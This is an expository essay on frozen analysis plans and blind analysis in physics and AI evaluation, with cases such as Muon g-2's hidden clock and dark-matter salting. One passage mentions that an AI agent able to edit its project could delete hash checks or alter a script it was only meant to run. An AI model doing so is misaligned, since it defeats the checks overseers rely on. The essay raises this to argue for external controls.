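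Identical software did not always give the same result on different machines. Seven evaluations passed in all 42 runs on one machine and failed in all 42 on another, although the code under test was the same. A reader who gets a different result from frozen code should therefore not assume that someone tampered with it.

Shen and Zhong (2026) give an example of a thorough freeze in *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*, a study of decoders, which are programs that work out how to correct errors in a quantum computer. Their manifest, a list of everything in the freeze, gives the size and SHA-256 hash of each file that can affect a verdict. It also records the operating system, the version of every software library, and whether the code had changes not yet saved to its version history.

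### Checks that run with the experiment

Shen and Zhong's manifests also form a chain because each freeze identifies the one it replaces, so a reader who finds the third freeze knows to ask for the first two. As with any hash chain, this is reliable only if an outsider already holds one of the hashes.

Ding and colleagues uploaded the protocol, code, random seeds, analysis script and predictions to a repository before collecting the data for the main test. The program that runs the experiment compares its files with this sealed version and will not start if they differ.

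*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fast AI model called Jev could sort alarms in water networks into cyberattacks, physical faults, faulty sensors and harmless changes. In each of six rounds, the team hashed the question for the model, the code and the analysis script before generating the test data. The script then analysed each dataset once, and it will not overwrite its own output, which guards against repeated analysis.

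A few lines can combine the two checks:

```
if the hash of the frozen files differs from the published hash: stop
if the output file already exists: stop
run the analysis and save the output
```

Anyone who can edit this program can delete the first two lines, change the stored hash, delete the old output or run a copy in another folder. A check that the author can edit therefore works only if the author chooses to follow it, whether the author is a person or an AI agent with permission to change the files in its own project.

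Such checks are still useful because many of the mistakes they prevent come from carelessness. A researcher may forget that they adjusted an exclusion rule last week, and an agent may try to fix a script that it was only supposed to run. Guarding against deliberate changes requires someone else to hold the hash, and preferably the data too. If the researcher releases the raw data, a reader can run the frozen code and see whether it gives the published verdict. This exposes a changed analysis even if the researcher disabled every check. A release gate, which runs the code outside the researcher's control, can prevent the change.

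Freezing an analysis plan does not show what the researcher had already seen. Mu and colleagues simulated their test data from seeds they had chosen, so they could have generated the data and looked at it before the freeze. There is no sign that they did, but drawing the seeds from a public source after the freeze would have ruled it out.

### When the frozen code is wrong

The main objection to frozen code, and a serious one, is that the data may contain something nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of error message from a model provider or the effects of a bug that no simulation triggered. Following the plan then gives a wrong answer, but changing it gives the researcher a new choice after seeing the results. Researchers can address this by writing branches into the code in advance, by amending the plan before seeing the results, or by reporting both the frozen and the corrected result.

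**Branches written in advance** handle problems that a researcher can foresee, such as failed calls and missing data. They work best when the program applies them automatically. Mu and colleagues had a rule that a failed call to Jev counts as a wrong answer. When one call failed in the third round, they left that case out, scored the other 199, and disclosed the deviation. Leaving out one case in 200 makes little difference, but a script that applied the rule automatically would have counted the failed call as wrong.

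One branch in a frozen analysis plan can make a large experiment inconclusive. Ding and colleagues extended their first study to 63 more tasks and predicted that the tests would reject no fixes. As a control, the official solution to each eligible task had to pass three times with the downloads it needed. The solution to one task crashed once, so under the frozen rule the whole extension was inconclusive after 3,237 runs. The team did not drop the task or repeat the run.

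The crash was intermittent and had little to do with the question. But the tests had rejected a fix on only two tasks, including this one, so dropping it would have removed half of the evidence against the team's own prediction. A better branch, which Ding and colleagues now recommend, would run each official solution several times at the start and exclude unstable tasks before anyone sees how the other fixes perform.

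Shen and Zhong inserted faults into a decoder and compared several ways of finding them. One method checked every answer against an exact solution, so it should have caught all 219 faults that changed the correction. The protocol stated in advance that a lower count would mean the method was programmed incorrectly. The first run caught 215 because the program had checked only one of several equivalent descriptions of each problem. After the repair, it caught all 219, and Shen and Zhong report both figures.

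The branch was reasonable here because the design determined the right answer. It would be dangerous in an ordinary experiment, where a researcher who took a failed prediction as proof of a bug could keep changing the code until its results agreed with the hypothesis.

Researchers can amend a frozen plan when they find a problem before seeing the data it affects. Ding and colleagues made five amendments, each dated and uploaded before the data it concerned. They also added four notes after seeing the data. These changed the reporting and added a descriptive statistic, but did not change the runs or the decision rule. A trial stage on separate tasks let them find practical problems without using up the tasks reserved for the main test.

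The date of an amendment doesn't show whether the researcher had already run the experiment privately. Amendments are therefore more convincing when someone else controls access to the data.

If new data are easy to obtain, the researcher can instead freeze the revised plan and test it on a fresh dataset. Mu and colleagues did this between rounds, using old test data only for development. One method they tested accepted Jev's verdict when Jev classified an alarm as harmless and otherwise followed a set of hand-written rules. On the four datasets used to design and check it, the method scored an average of 0.047 higher than the rules alone, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. On two fresh datasets, it scored 0.001 lower. Without the fresh test, they would probably have published the earlier gain as a real improvement.

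Rerunning a language-model experiment may cost only a few dollars, so a bug in the analysis code is a poor reason to rely on a repaired analysis of the old data. But the researcher has to report the earlier rounds too, so that readers can see how many attempts were made.

When the researcher already has the data and can't collect more, the remaining option is to report both results. In one good example from Claesen and colleagues' sample, the researchers excluded eight participants under a planned rule and four more under a new one, stated which exclusions were planned, and reported that including the four did not change any result.

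Shen and Zhong used a solver to find the best possible correction for 800 decoding problems, and two decoders appeared to match it on 799. On the remaining problem, both decoders found a correction with an objective value of 40,782, lower than the 40,784 that the solver had reported as the minimum. The solver had been left on its default setting, which let it stop once it was within 0.01% of the best answer. With the tolerance set to zero, the decoders matched it on all 800. Shen and Zhong kept the uncorrected run in their public files. They also solved 1,096 other problems again under both settings and found no change.

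Readers can easily accept this correction because no valid answer can be below the minimum, but many corrections are less clear-cut. If an outlier rule seems obviously too strict to a researcher who has seen the results, the frozen result should still be the main one and the new analysis should be labeled exploratory. Ding and colleagues label two of their later analyses "exploratory-unsealed" because they had revised the scripts after registering them.

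Researchers also need to report the verdict of the frozen analysis where people will see it. In their fifth round, Mu and colleagues tested whether adding their fast screen made a slower AI reviewer less accurate. They had planned eight tests, so their correction for multiple testing required p ≤ 0.0083 for one comparison, and the result was 0.0117. They had since excluded four of the tests, and correcting only for the remaining four would have raised the threshold to 0.0167, which the comparison would have met. To their credit, they kept the original rule and reported the test as not met.

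However, this verdict is in the supplement. In the abstract, the team writes that the method stayed within the allowed margin on all four datasets from the other networks. This is true of the confidence intervals, but a reader would not guess that one planned test had failed. Copying the program's verdict into the abstract word for word would prevent this.

Disclosing every correction still leaves a bias, because researchers tend to look for bugs when a result seems wrong. Shen and Zhong found one error because a score was lower than predicted, and the other because a value was impossible. An error that produced the expected numbers might have gone unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this bias by finishing and checking the code while the real result is hidden from them, as particle physicists do.

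## How particle physicists hide the answer from themselves

In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be about 340 degrees. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) reports that Dunnington let his machinist choose the exact angle and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could check and correct everything else, but he could not see whether a correction moved the ratio towards the value he expected. He warned in his paper that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value", because a researcher can look for corrections that shift the result in the desired direction.

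In a blind analysis, physicists keep the result or data hidden until the final step, called unblinding. A team with a new detector can't write all of its analysis code in advance, because it has to learn from the data how the detector behaves. Blind analysis lets the team keep making choices after seeing data, as long as nobody can see how those choices affect the answer.

Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for signs that physicists steer towards expected values. They compared about 80 published measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the average that was current when each came out and with the modern average. If the measurements differed from an average only as much as their stated uncertainties implied, chi-squared, a standard measure of scatter, should have been about 83. It was 131 around the old averages and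 250 around the modern ones, so the results lay closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now. This is suggestive, but Klein and Roodman picked the four quantities themselves, and they point out that experiments using the same technique may share an undiscovered error.

### How small choices add up

Particle physicists select events with cuts, which are rules such as "keep only events above this energy". Often a range of settings for a cut works equally well. But the number of events that pass varies a little by chance from one setting to the next, and an analyst who can see the result may prefer the settings that improve it.

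Klein and Roodman calculated how much this can matter in a search for a new signal among background events:

S = (A′₁/A₁ × … × A′ₘ/Aₘ − 1) × √(N × A₁ × … × Aₘ)

Here N is the number of events in the signal region before any cuts, and m is the number of cuts. Aᵢ is the fraction of background that cut i keeps on average, and A′ᵢ is the fraction it keeps in the signal region of this particular dataset after tuning. S is the size of the false signal in sigmas, where one sigma is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In their example there are 2,500 events, all background, and ten cuts that should each keep 90%:

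1. Ten cuts together keep 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% of the events, or about 872.
2. Chance alone makes this number vary by about √872 = 29.5.
3. Suppose that tuning raises the fraction each cut keeps by 1%, from 90% to 90.9%. Over ten cuts this compounds to 1.01¹⁰ = 1.105.
4. The analyst therefore finds about 963 events instead of 872. The excess of 91 is 3.1 times the normal variation.

Physicists would take a 3.1 sigma excess seriously, because chance alone would produce one at least that large in only about one in a thousand experiments. None of the cuts used to select the data would look wrong on its own.

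Klein and Roodman add that a 1% bias in every cut is not easy to produce. For the first cut, chance changes the number of surviving events by only about 15 in 2,250, or 0.7%, so the analyst would have to tune hard or be lucky. A program that tries many settings for every cut would produce such a bias much more easily.

Bias can also enter through decisions about single events. Nearly every event has something unusual about it, so an analyst searching for a very rare process can usually find a reason to keep or drop a given event. Klein and Roodman think the most common bias comes from no longer looking for mistakes once the result agrees with expectations.

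Different measurements need different kinds of blinding:

| Technique | What analysts can't see | What they can still see | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal box | Events in the region where a signal would appear | All other events | Searches for a rare process with a known signature |
| Hidden offset | The true value of the result | All the data, and how well the model fits | Precise measurements of one number |
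| Hidden asymmetry | The difference between two groups in a plot | The general shape of the plot | Results that are visible in the data |
| Added or removed events | How many of the events are real signals | Events from every region | Counts, and searches with changeable noise |
| Partial data | Most of the data | A small sample, in full | Searches for a signal that could appear anywhere |

Klein and Roodman doubt that any blinding method can work when people pick out signals by looking at events one at a time.

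### A box around the signal

Roodman traces the hidden signal box to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory around 1990. It searched for kaons (short-lived particles) that decayed into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, did not predict this decay, and the experiment could have detected it at a rate as low as one in 10¹¹ kaon decays.

For each event, the team measured the combined mass of the muon and electron and their sideways momentum relative to the kaon beam. A real decay would show the mass of a kaon and almost no sideways momentum. The team hid the events in a box around that point and tuned their cuts on a sideband, a region beside the box with more sideways momentum. Most of the background came from an ordinary kaon decay that can look similar but usually gives a lower mass. When the team opened the box, they found no events,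 so they published an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

Hiding the box works only if physicists know where the signal would be and can predict the background in the box from events outside it. Suppose the strips on either side of the box, each as wide as the box, contain four events and two events. If the background changes smoothly, the box should contain about three background events. The analysts write down this prediction before opening the box.

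The box should also be larger than the final signal region is likely to be. Analysts can still shrink the region while the box is closed, but they can't fairly extend it into an area they have already seen.

Analysts can sometimes infer a result from hidden data by counting the missing events. In *DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018), the team expected few or no candidate events to survive its cuts, so this count could have revealed the result. The software therefore also hid other events at random, each with a probability of 2 in 100,000, so that analysts could learn little from the count. Before the final unblinding, the team also opened parts of the hidden data outside the search region to test its background predictions.

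The main drawback of a hidden box is that it can keep analysts from noticing something unexpected in the data. Klein and Roodman quote a well-known physicist who searched for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that it happened at most about once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then the physicist heard that another laboratory had seen the decay about once in 10,000, looked in the right part of the data, and found a signal that had been visible since the first day. That analysis was not blind, but a hidden box creates the same risk that analysts will spend months on background that hardly affects the result.

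### An offset on the answer

In a precision measurement, all the data contribute to the answer, so physicists can't hide only the data that contain the signal. They can instead hide the answer by adding an unknown constant to it. Klein and Roodman credit the KTeV experiment with the first use of this method.

KTeV measured ε′/ε, a number that describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 sigma, and theorists' estimates ranged from a few times 10⁻⁴ to perhaps 15 × 10⁻⁴, so a biased analyst would have had several values to aim for. KTeV's fitting program displayed only a hidden value:

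hidden value = s × (ε′/ε) + C

A random number generator set s to +1 or −1 and drew C from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width of about 60 × 10⁻⁴. KTeV aimed for a precision of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, so C was usually much larger than any effect the analysts were studying.

Suppose the real result is 20, in units of 10⁻⁴, s is −1 and C is 45. The program displays 25. The analysts then improve a correction, which raises the real result to 22, and the program displays 23. They learn that the improvement changed the result by 2 units, which they need to know to estimate the uncertainty. But they can't tell whether the result rose or fell, or whether it moved closer to an earlier experiment's result.

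The offset interfered little with the rest of the work. KTeV had to correct for a difference of about 10% in how well its detector recorded two types of kaon, and to understand that correction to within 0.1%. The analysts could do this by comparing real data with simulations. They were not allowed to combine the four decay rates that give ε′/ε, but they could study the charged and neutral decays separately. However, they had to remove the random sign early, because they could not fully evaluate the uncertainties without knowing which way each change moved the result. They removed the constant one week before announcing the first result.

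The hidden number can also be part of the apparatus, as Dunnington's angle was. In 1985 a group at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity to about one part in 10,000 while knowing the mass of one of its test weights only to within 1%, because someone outside the group kept the exact value. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment that adds a secret offset of up to 8 kHz to its microwave frequency and leaves the encrypted value with an outsider.

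### Plots that give the answer away

An offset does not hide a result that analysts can read from a plot. BABAR, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, measured sin 2β, a number that describes a difference between B mesons and their antiparticles. Other evidence suggested a value of about 0.7. BABAR hid the fitted number as KTeV had done, but analysts also had to check plots of decay times.

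BABAR produced B mesons in pairs and measured the time between the two decays, Δt, which can be positive or negative. If particles and antiparticles behave differently, the plot for one group leans to the left and the plot for the other leans to the right, almost like mirror images. Anyone who saw the two plots side by side could estimate the answer. The team therefore plotted a disguised time:

hidden Δt = s × tag × Δt + offset

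The tag is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, which flips one of the plots so that both lean the same way. The unknown sign s hides which way they lean. Because the unknown offset hides where zero is, analysts can't easily tell how far the plots lean.

The fitting program still used the true times, so drawing its smooth curve over the data would have revealed the asymmetry. The analysts instead plotted only the differences between the data and the curve.

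After two rounds of the measurement, the team found that it did not need this disguise. The asymmetry disappears when analysts plot both groups together, and that combined plot was good enough for checking the fit. Klein and Roodman recommend keeping any blinding as simple and narrow as possible. BABAR also made unblinding part of its internal review, so a wider group had to be satisfied with an analysis before anyone saw the result.

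### False events among the real ones

An answer is harder to hide when it is a count, because analysts can count the events themselves. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada had this problem when it measured the flow of neutrinos from the sun a second time. It counted neutrons that the neutrinos released in a tank of heavy water, and the team didn't want its first result to influence the second.

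Cosmic-ray muons also release neutrons, which look almost identical to those from neutrinos. SNO normally discarded all data from the 20 seconds after a muon passed through. For the blind analysis, it left a short gap in this rule, and the analysts did not know exactly when the gap began or how long it lasted. The data therefore included an unknown number of neutrons from muons, roughly as many as the team expected from neutrinos.

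This still left the analysts with a clue, because the true count could not be higher than the number they saw. If that number had seemed low, they might have looked harder for lost events than for extra background. SNO therefore also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20 and 40%. After that, the count could be too high or too low, so the analysts could not infer the answer from it.

The second measurement gave 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million for the first, and its statistical uncertainty was just over half as large. The agreement is more convincing because the analysts could not have aimed for it, although the same detector error could still affect both results.

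Dark-matter researchers use a similar method called salting. They mix artificial signals into the data and learn only at the end which ones were artificial. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked in LUX, a tank of liquid xenon deep under South Dakota. A particle that hits the xenon produces two pulses of light, one immediately and one when the electrons it frees reach the surface of the liquid. The team made the artificial signals by pairing real pulses from calibration data it had set aside, choosing pairs that resembled a hit by dark matter.

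The analysts did not know how many false events there were or how their energies were distributed. A person outside the collaboration kept a list of when the events occurred. The team could formally request the list only after settling its selection rules, detection efficiencies and statistical models.

Agnese, Aralis and colleagues (2018), in *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit*, give a more detailed account. CDMSlite used a germanium detector in a Minnesota mine, and vibrations from its cooling equipment produced a lot of noise that changed over time. The analysts needed to see all types of event to deal with this noise, which ruled out a hidden box. The salting worked in four steps:

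1. A program chose a secret number of real events, between 280 and 840, and marked them for replacement.
2. It drew an energy for each artificial event from a distribution with two more secret parameters.
3. It built the signals from recorded detector noise and standard pulse shapes, scaled to match real calibration events.
4. An experienced volunteer compared the artificial events with the real ones. When the volunteer found a problem, the team fixed it and started the whole procedure again. The volunteer then took no part in analysing the salted data.

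The analysts knew this procedure and the permitted ranges, but not the values. The team chose the range so that the artificial signal left after the cuts would be one to three times the size of the weakest real signal it expected to be able to rule out. If the analysts had noticed an excess, they could not have known whether it was dark matter or salt. They also knew that the replaced events would return at the end, so they had less reason to tune their cuts to the events they could see.

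At the unblinding, the physicists learned that 393 events were artificial. Of these, 105 had survived the cuts, compared with 401 real events. The experiment found no sign of dark matter.

Salting works only if analysts cannot tell the false events from real ones, and *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) notes that believable false events can be hard to make. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, has avoided part of this problem by using actuators to create a false signal in the instrument itself, so that the signal passes through the same equipment as a real one.

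### Looking at only part of the data

Physicists can also develop the analysis on a small random sample and apply it unchanged to the rest, much as machine-learning researchers hold back a test set. This is one of the few options in a search for a new particle of unknown mass, because the signal could appear almost anywhere. LIGO tuned its analysis on 10% of the data in a search for gravitational-wave bursts, then left that 10% out of the result. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened only 0.5% of its data and combined this with a hidden box.

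Choosing cuts on a sample of the data works because a cut that happens to favour chance fluctuations in the sample has no such advantage in the remaining data. But the sample has to be representative. It has to cover any changes in the detector's behaviour during the day, and if events tend to occur in clusters, physicists have to select whole blocks of time instead of single events.

The size of the sample is a compromise. Klein and Roodman recommend leaving it out of the final result if it exceeds 30% of the data. Discarding 30% raises the statistical uncertainty by about 20%, compared with 5% for discarding 10%. But a small sample reveals little about rare background. If a 10% sample contains no background events, the other 90% could contain up to 27, at the 95% confidence level.

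Used alone, partial data protects only against fitting the analysis to chance fluctuations. It doesn't stop analysts from working towards an expected value, because the sample gives them a rough estimate of the result. A 10% sample measures the result about a third as precisely as the full data.

### The muon g-2 experiment

Physicists on the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab hid the answer from themselves twice. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number, g, slightly larger than 2. The experiment measured the anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2. The Standard Model predicts the anomaly very precisely, so a clear disagreement between measurement and prediction could be a sign of unknown particles.

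The team knew two values that could have influenced its analysis. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured 0.00116592092, and in 2020 theorists agreed on a prediction of 0.00116591810. These differ by only 2.4 parts per million (ppm), but that is more than 3.5 sigma. A physicist hoping for new particles might have preferred a result near the Brookhaven value, and a sceptic might have preferred one near the prediction.

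The muons circle in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. As they travel, their magnetic axes slowly rotate relative to their direction of motion, at a frequency that depends on the anomaly and the magnetic field. When the muons decay, they release positrons, and 24 detectors around the ring record them. The number of high-energy positrons rises and falls as the axes rotate:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/τ) × [1 + A cos(ωt + φ)]

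The first part describes how the muons decay, with a lifetime τ of about 64 microseconds. The part in brackets describes the oscillation, and ω is the frequency the team wants to measure. The team combines ω with a separate measurement of the magnetic field to get the anomaly.

Measuring a frequency requires a clock, and the detectors' master clock had a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon*, explain that two Fermilab staff from outside the collaboration set it to a secret frequency between 39,997 and 39,999 kHz. The clock therefore ran 25 to 75 ppm slow, and analysts who assumed 40 MHz got a precession frequency that was too high by the same proportion. This 50 ppm range is about twenty times the gap between Brookhaven's value and the theoretical one.

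According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (Girotti, 2022), only those two people knew the true frequency, and the clock received a new secret offset before each run of data-taking. The team published its first result in 2021 and from then on knew roughly what the next one should be, so the analysts could have removed the old offset themselves if it had still applied.

The team also had to check that the master clock was steady without learning its frequency, so it compared the clock with a second one whose frequency was also secret. A constant difference between the two frequencies showed that the master clock was stable.

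The slow clock left almost everything else visible. It shortened all recorded times by the same factor, so the analysts could still see whether their model fitted the data and whether different detectors agreed. They could also find the effects of small oscillations in the muon beam. Ignoring these oscillations would have shifted the result by about 0.1 ppm.

**The hidden phrase.** For the first result, six teams analysed the data independently and produced eleven values of ω for each part of the data. This is a good way to find mistakes, but only if the teams don't adjust their work to match one another. Each team therefore added its own offset in software:

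1. The team chose a phrase.
2. A program computed the phrase's MD5 hash, which has 128 bits, and divided it into four seeds of 32 bits.
3. The seeds started a random number generator, which drew an offset, ΔR. It was equally likely to fall anywhere between −24 and +24 ppm, apart from a slight blurring at the ends.
4. The fitting program displayed R, which included this offset.

The displayed R and the measured frequency are related by

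ω = ω_ref × [1 − (R − ΔR) × 10⁻⁶]

where ω_ref is a fixed reference frequency. One published fit, for example, gives R as −16.01 ± 0.68 ppm. This shows how precise the fit is, but nobody can work out ω from it without ΔR and the true speed of the clock.

The same phrase always gives the same offset, so a team could compare its own fits from week to week. MD5's known weakness is harmless here because the teams didn't need the phrase to prove anything to outsiders. However, anyone with the phrase and the program could calculate the offset, so this second layer, unlike the clock, relied on the teams choosing not to.

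The teams unblinded their results in two stages. When all of them had finished their checks and estimated their uncertainties, they first switched to a common offset that was still unknown, a step physicists call relative unblinding. This let them see whether their results agreed without revealing the answer.

*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) reports that, in the experiment's last round of analysis, this comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion (ppb), well below the statistical uncertainty of 114 ppb. The teams could make these corrections without knowing whether the changes brought the answer closer to theory.

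The collaboration learned the clock's true frequency only after it had frozen the analysis and, for the first result, decided to publish. It therefore could not choose to publish only if it liked the answer. Hiding the number would not prevent that bias by itself, and neither would a hash commitment that is never opened.

The first result agreed with Brookhaven's. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, June 2026) uses data from all six years and gives an anomaly of 0.001165920705. The uncertainty is 127 parts per billion, slightly better than the goal of 140. The value is within 0.2 parts per million of Brookhaven's, well inside the older measurement's uncertainty. Theorists are still working on the prediction, so the result does not settle whether there are unknown particles.

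### When the signal is everywhere

Cosmologists can't put a box around their signal because, as *Smokescreen* (Loureiro, Muir and colleagues, 2026) explains, it is spread across an entire survey. It consists of statistical patterns, such as how strongly the shapes and positions of galaxies are related at different distances. Cosmologists summarise these patterns in a long list of numbers, the data vector, and use it to estimate the properties of the universe.

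They could hide only the final estimates, but the analysts would then work with the true data vector throughout and could compare it with theoretical predictions. Altering the original catalogue of galaxies would hide more, but this is difficult when a survey combines several kinds of measurement, which all have to remain consistent. Smokescreen, a program written for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey of the sky, changes the data vector instead. It makes the data look as if they came from a slightly different universe, in five steps:

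1. For each cosmological parameter that the team wants to hide, the program draws a shift from a distribution that the user has chosen. Together the shifts are Δθ.
2. It adds them to a reference set of parameters: θ_blind = θ_ref + Δθ.
3. It calculates the data vector that theory predicts for each set, d_ref and d_blind, keeping all other settings the same.
4. It takes the difference, f = d_blind − d_ref. For some kinds of data it uses the ratio.
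5. It adds f to the observed data, or multiplies by the ratio, and gives the analysts the result.

Suppose theory predicts 10.0 for one entry in the reference universe and 10.6 in the blinded one. The program adds the difference, 0.6, to the measured value, so if the telescope measured 9.8, the analysts see 10.4. It shifts every other entry by the difference between that entry's two predictions, so the altered data remain consistent with one another.

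The analysts also need to tell whether their model fits. The observed data are roughly what theory predicts for the true parameters, plus noise. Adding f gives roughly what theory predicts for the true parameters plus Δθ, with the same noise, so the best estimates move but the quality of the fit hardly changes. If a faulty measurement caused a poor fit in the original data, it should cause a similar misfit in the blinded data. This reasoning holds only if the shifts are small enough for the predictions to change roughly in proportion to them.

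Loureiro and colleagues tested this on a simulated data vector with 415 entries. They shifted two parameters: A_s, which describes how uneven the early universe was, and w, which describes dark energy. Blind A raised A_s by 5.2% and lowered w by 0.1, and Blind B did the opposite. They measured the quality of the fit by reduced chi-squared, which is near 1 for a good fit to real, noisy data:

| Data | Best estimate of A_s (× 10⁻⁹) | Best estimate of w | Reduced chi-squared |
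|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.88 | −0.99 | 0.0039 |
| Blind A | 1.97 | −1.09 | 0.0084 |
| Blind B | 1.79 | −0.90 | 0.0069 |

The estimates moved by almost exactly the intended amounts. Reduced chi-squared was close to zero because the simulated data contained no noise, and it rose by less than 0.005. With real noise, it would vary by about 0.07 by chance, so the analysts would not notice the rise. This was an easy test, with only three free parameters, and the team plans a fuller one. The Kilo-Degree Survey, another large survey of galaxies, is already using the program for its next main analysis.

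After writing the blinded file, Smokescreen encrypts the original and, by default, deletes the unencrypted copy. It saves the key as a separate file, which a blinding committee can keep until the team has frozen its analysis. This mainly prevents accidental unblinding, because the blinded file also records the random seed, which a determined analyst could use to work out the shift.

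## What blind analysis has and has not prevented

Blind analysis is worth the extra work only if physicists who can see their results steer them towards expected values. The historical evidence suggests that they do, but it is weaker than is commonly believed.

The best-known evidence is Klein and Roodman's finding that about 80 published measurements lay closer to the averages of their time than to modern ones. If the stated uncertainties are right, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, here roughly the number of measurements. The square root of the ratio shows how widely the measurements really scattered:

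| Compared with | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | Scatter relative to stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average at the time | 131.2 | 83 | 1.26 |
| The modern average | 249.7 | About 82 | 1.75 |

The measurements scattered around the old averages 26% more than they should have, so they were not suspiciously close to those averages. Physicists had probably underestimated their errors. The only sign of bias is that the measurements scattered even more around the modern averages, and Klein and Roodman say this effect is not striking.

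They suggest two innocent explanations. Experiments that use the same technique may have shared errors, or physicists may have been unaware for years of a correction that would have moved all the old results towards the modern value. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, points out that the large shifts in the four series coincide with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that a new technique had arrived. A new technique would produce the same pattern even if nobody had favoured the old value.

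The history of speed-of-light measurements is harder to explain in this way. Four measurements from the 1930s were about 17 kilometres per second too low, although the experimenters used different techniques. Klein and Roodman quote a later study of these errors, which suggested that an investigator looks for mistakes until the result is close to the accepted value and then stops. Richard Feynman told a similar story about the charge of the electron. Physicists who got a value well above Robert Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, but they looked less hard when their value was closer to his.

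Bias could also make measurements agree with one another too well. Klein and Roodman mention two cases that physicists often cite. For the average lifetime of the B meson, chi-squared was 4.5 with 13 degrees of freedom, and a value that low would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. For a combined fit to solar neutrino data, chi-squared was 70.2 with 81 degrees of freedom. A value that low would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so the second case is hardly evidence of bias.

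In a later test, Rupert Croft and Matthew Dailey collected 637 measurements of cosmological parameters from 1990 to 2010. Of these, 28 were measurements of dark energy density published after 2003, when the WMAP satellite had already given a precise value. Only two of the 28 were more than one sigma from WMAP's result, although about nine should have been. If the measurements were independent, chance would produce so few only about 0.2% of the time. But they may not be independent, because cosmologists often combine their own data with other people's, and overly cautious uncertainties would also leave few results more than one sigma away.

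None of these cases proves that physicists biased their results. The stronger argument for blinding is that small choices can greatly change a result. Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, asks whether the historical evidence applies to searches for new particles, where there is no earlier value to aim for. The paper then gives an example of how bias could enter. Two events lie near the edge of a cut, and moving the cut slightly removes both but changes the share of real signals that the experiment would detect by only 2%. If the team expects no background, observing two events lets it rule out, at 90% confidence, any signal that would produce more than 5.3 events on average. With no events, the limit drops to 2.3, which makes it more than twice as strong.

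### When the box holds a surprise

Hiding the data prevents this kind of tuning until the team reveals the data. If the team then finds a mistake, it must either publish a result it no longer believes or change the analysis after seeing that result.

Klein and Roodman allow changes after unblinding as long as the paper describes the whole procedure and identifies what the team changed afterwards. They see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. Ideally, the team decides in advance what it will do in the most likely situations:

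| What the team finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Events that are clearly background, which a forgotten cut would have removed | Keep them and accept a weaker limit, or apply the cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics |
| More events than expected, but with the wrong properties for the signal | Interpret them as background, without adjusting cuts to remove particular events |
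| An error in the analysis | Correct it and report the correction |

This rule is weaker than the one for frozen code, under which the original result remains the main one. It depends on the team reporting its changes honestly, since a reader usually can't tell when the team added a cut.

In the LUX search for dark matter, Akerib and colleagues noticed two groups of faulty events after they removed the artificial events used for blinding. In the first group, a single light sensor at the edge of the detector had collected about 80% of the initial flash. That pattern fits light leaking in from outside the main volume, not a flash inside the liquid xenon. In the second group, the flash was concentrated in the upper sensors and lasted too long, as it would if a particle had hit the xenon gas above the liquid.

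The team added a cut for each group after unblinding, and disclosed this. It set both cuts using only calibration data, and each keeps more than 99% of real signals. These are good safeguards, because the team couldn't adjust the cuts to remove particular events from the search data. But the team looked for these faults only after seeing which events remained, and removing events tends to strengthen a limit. The cuts are credible mainly because each has a clear physical reason. The team also disclosed that blinding began three months into the run, so 31.82 of the 332 days of data were never blind.

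SuperCDMS, another dark-matter experiment, found an excess of apparently good events in a detector with a short-circuited electrode. According to Loer, the physicists later concluded that their background model had probably treated that electrode incorrectly. They kept the events, which they would have liked to explain away, and this made the experiment less sensitive to some kinds of dark matter.

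The Irvine group tested Newton's law of gravity with a weight whose exact mass it did not know. After learning the mass, it found improvements to its analysis, but it still published the original blind result and published the improved one later. Golub takes this to mean that the group published an analysis it knew to be wrong, because the analysis was blind. That seems too harsh. Klein and Roodman don't say that the first result was wrong, and the improvements they describe could have made a sound result more precise. Publishing both results also let readers see how far the changes had moved the answer.

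A team can also respond to an unwelcome surprise by not publishing. UBC's lecture slides *Blind Analyses* therefore include a commitment to publish in their definition of a blind analysis. They also allow the team to correct mistakes and warn that a blind result can still be wrong.

### Two blind measurements that disagree

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's influence on the result. A badly calibrated instrument or a wrong model gives the same wrong answer whether or not the analysis is blind.

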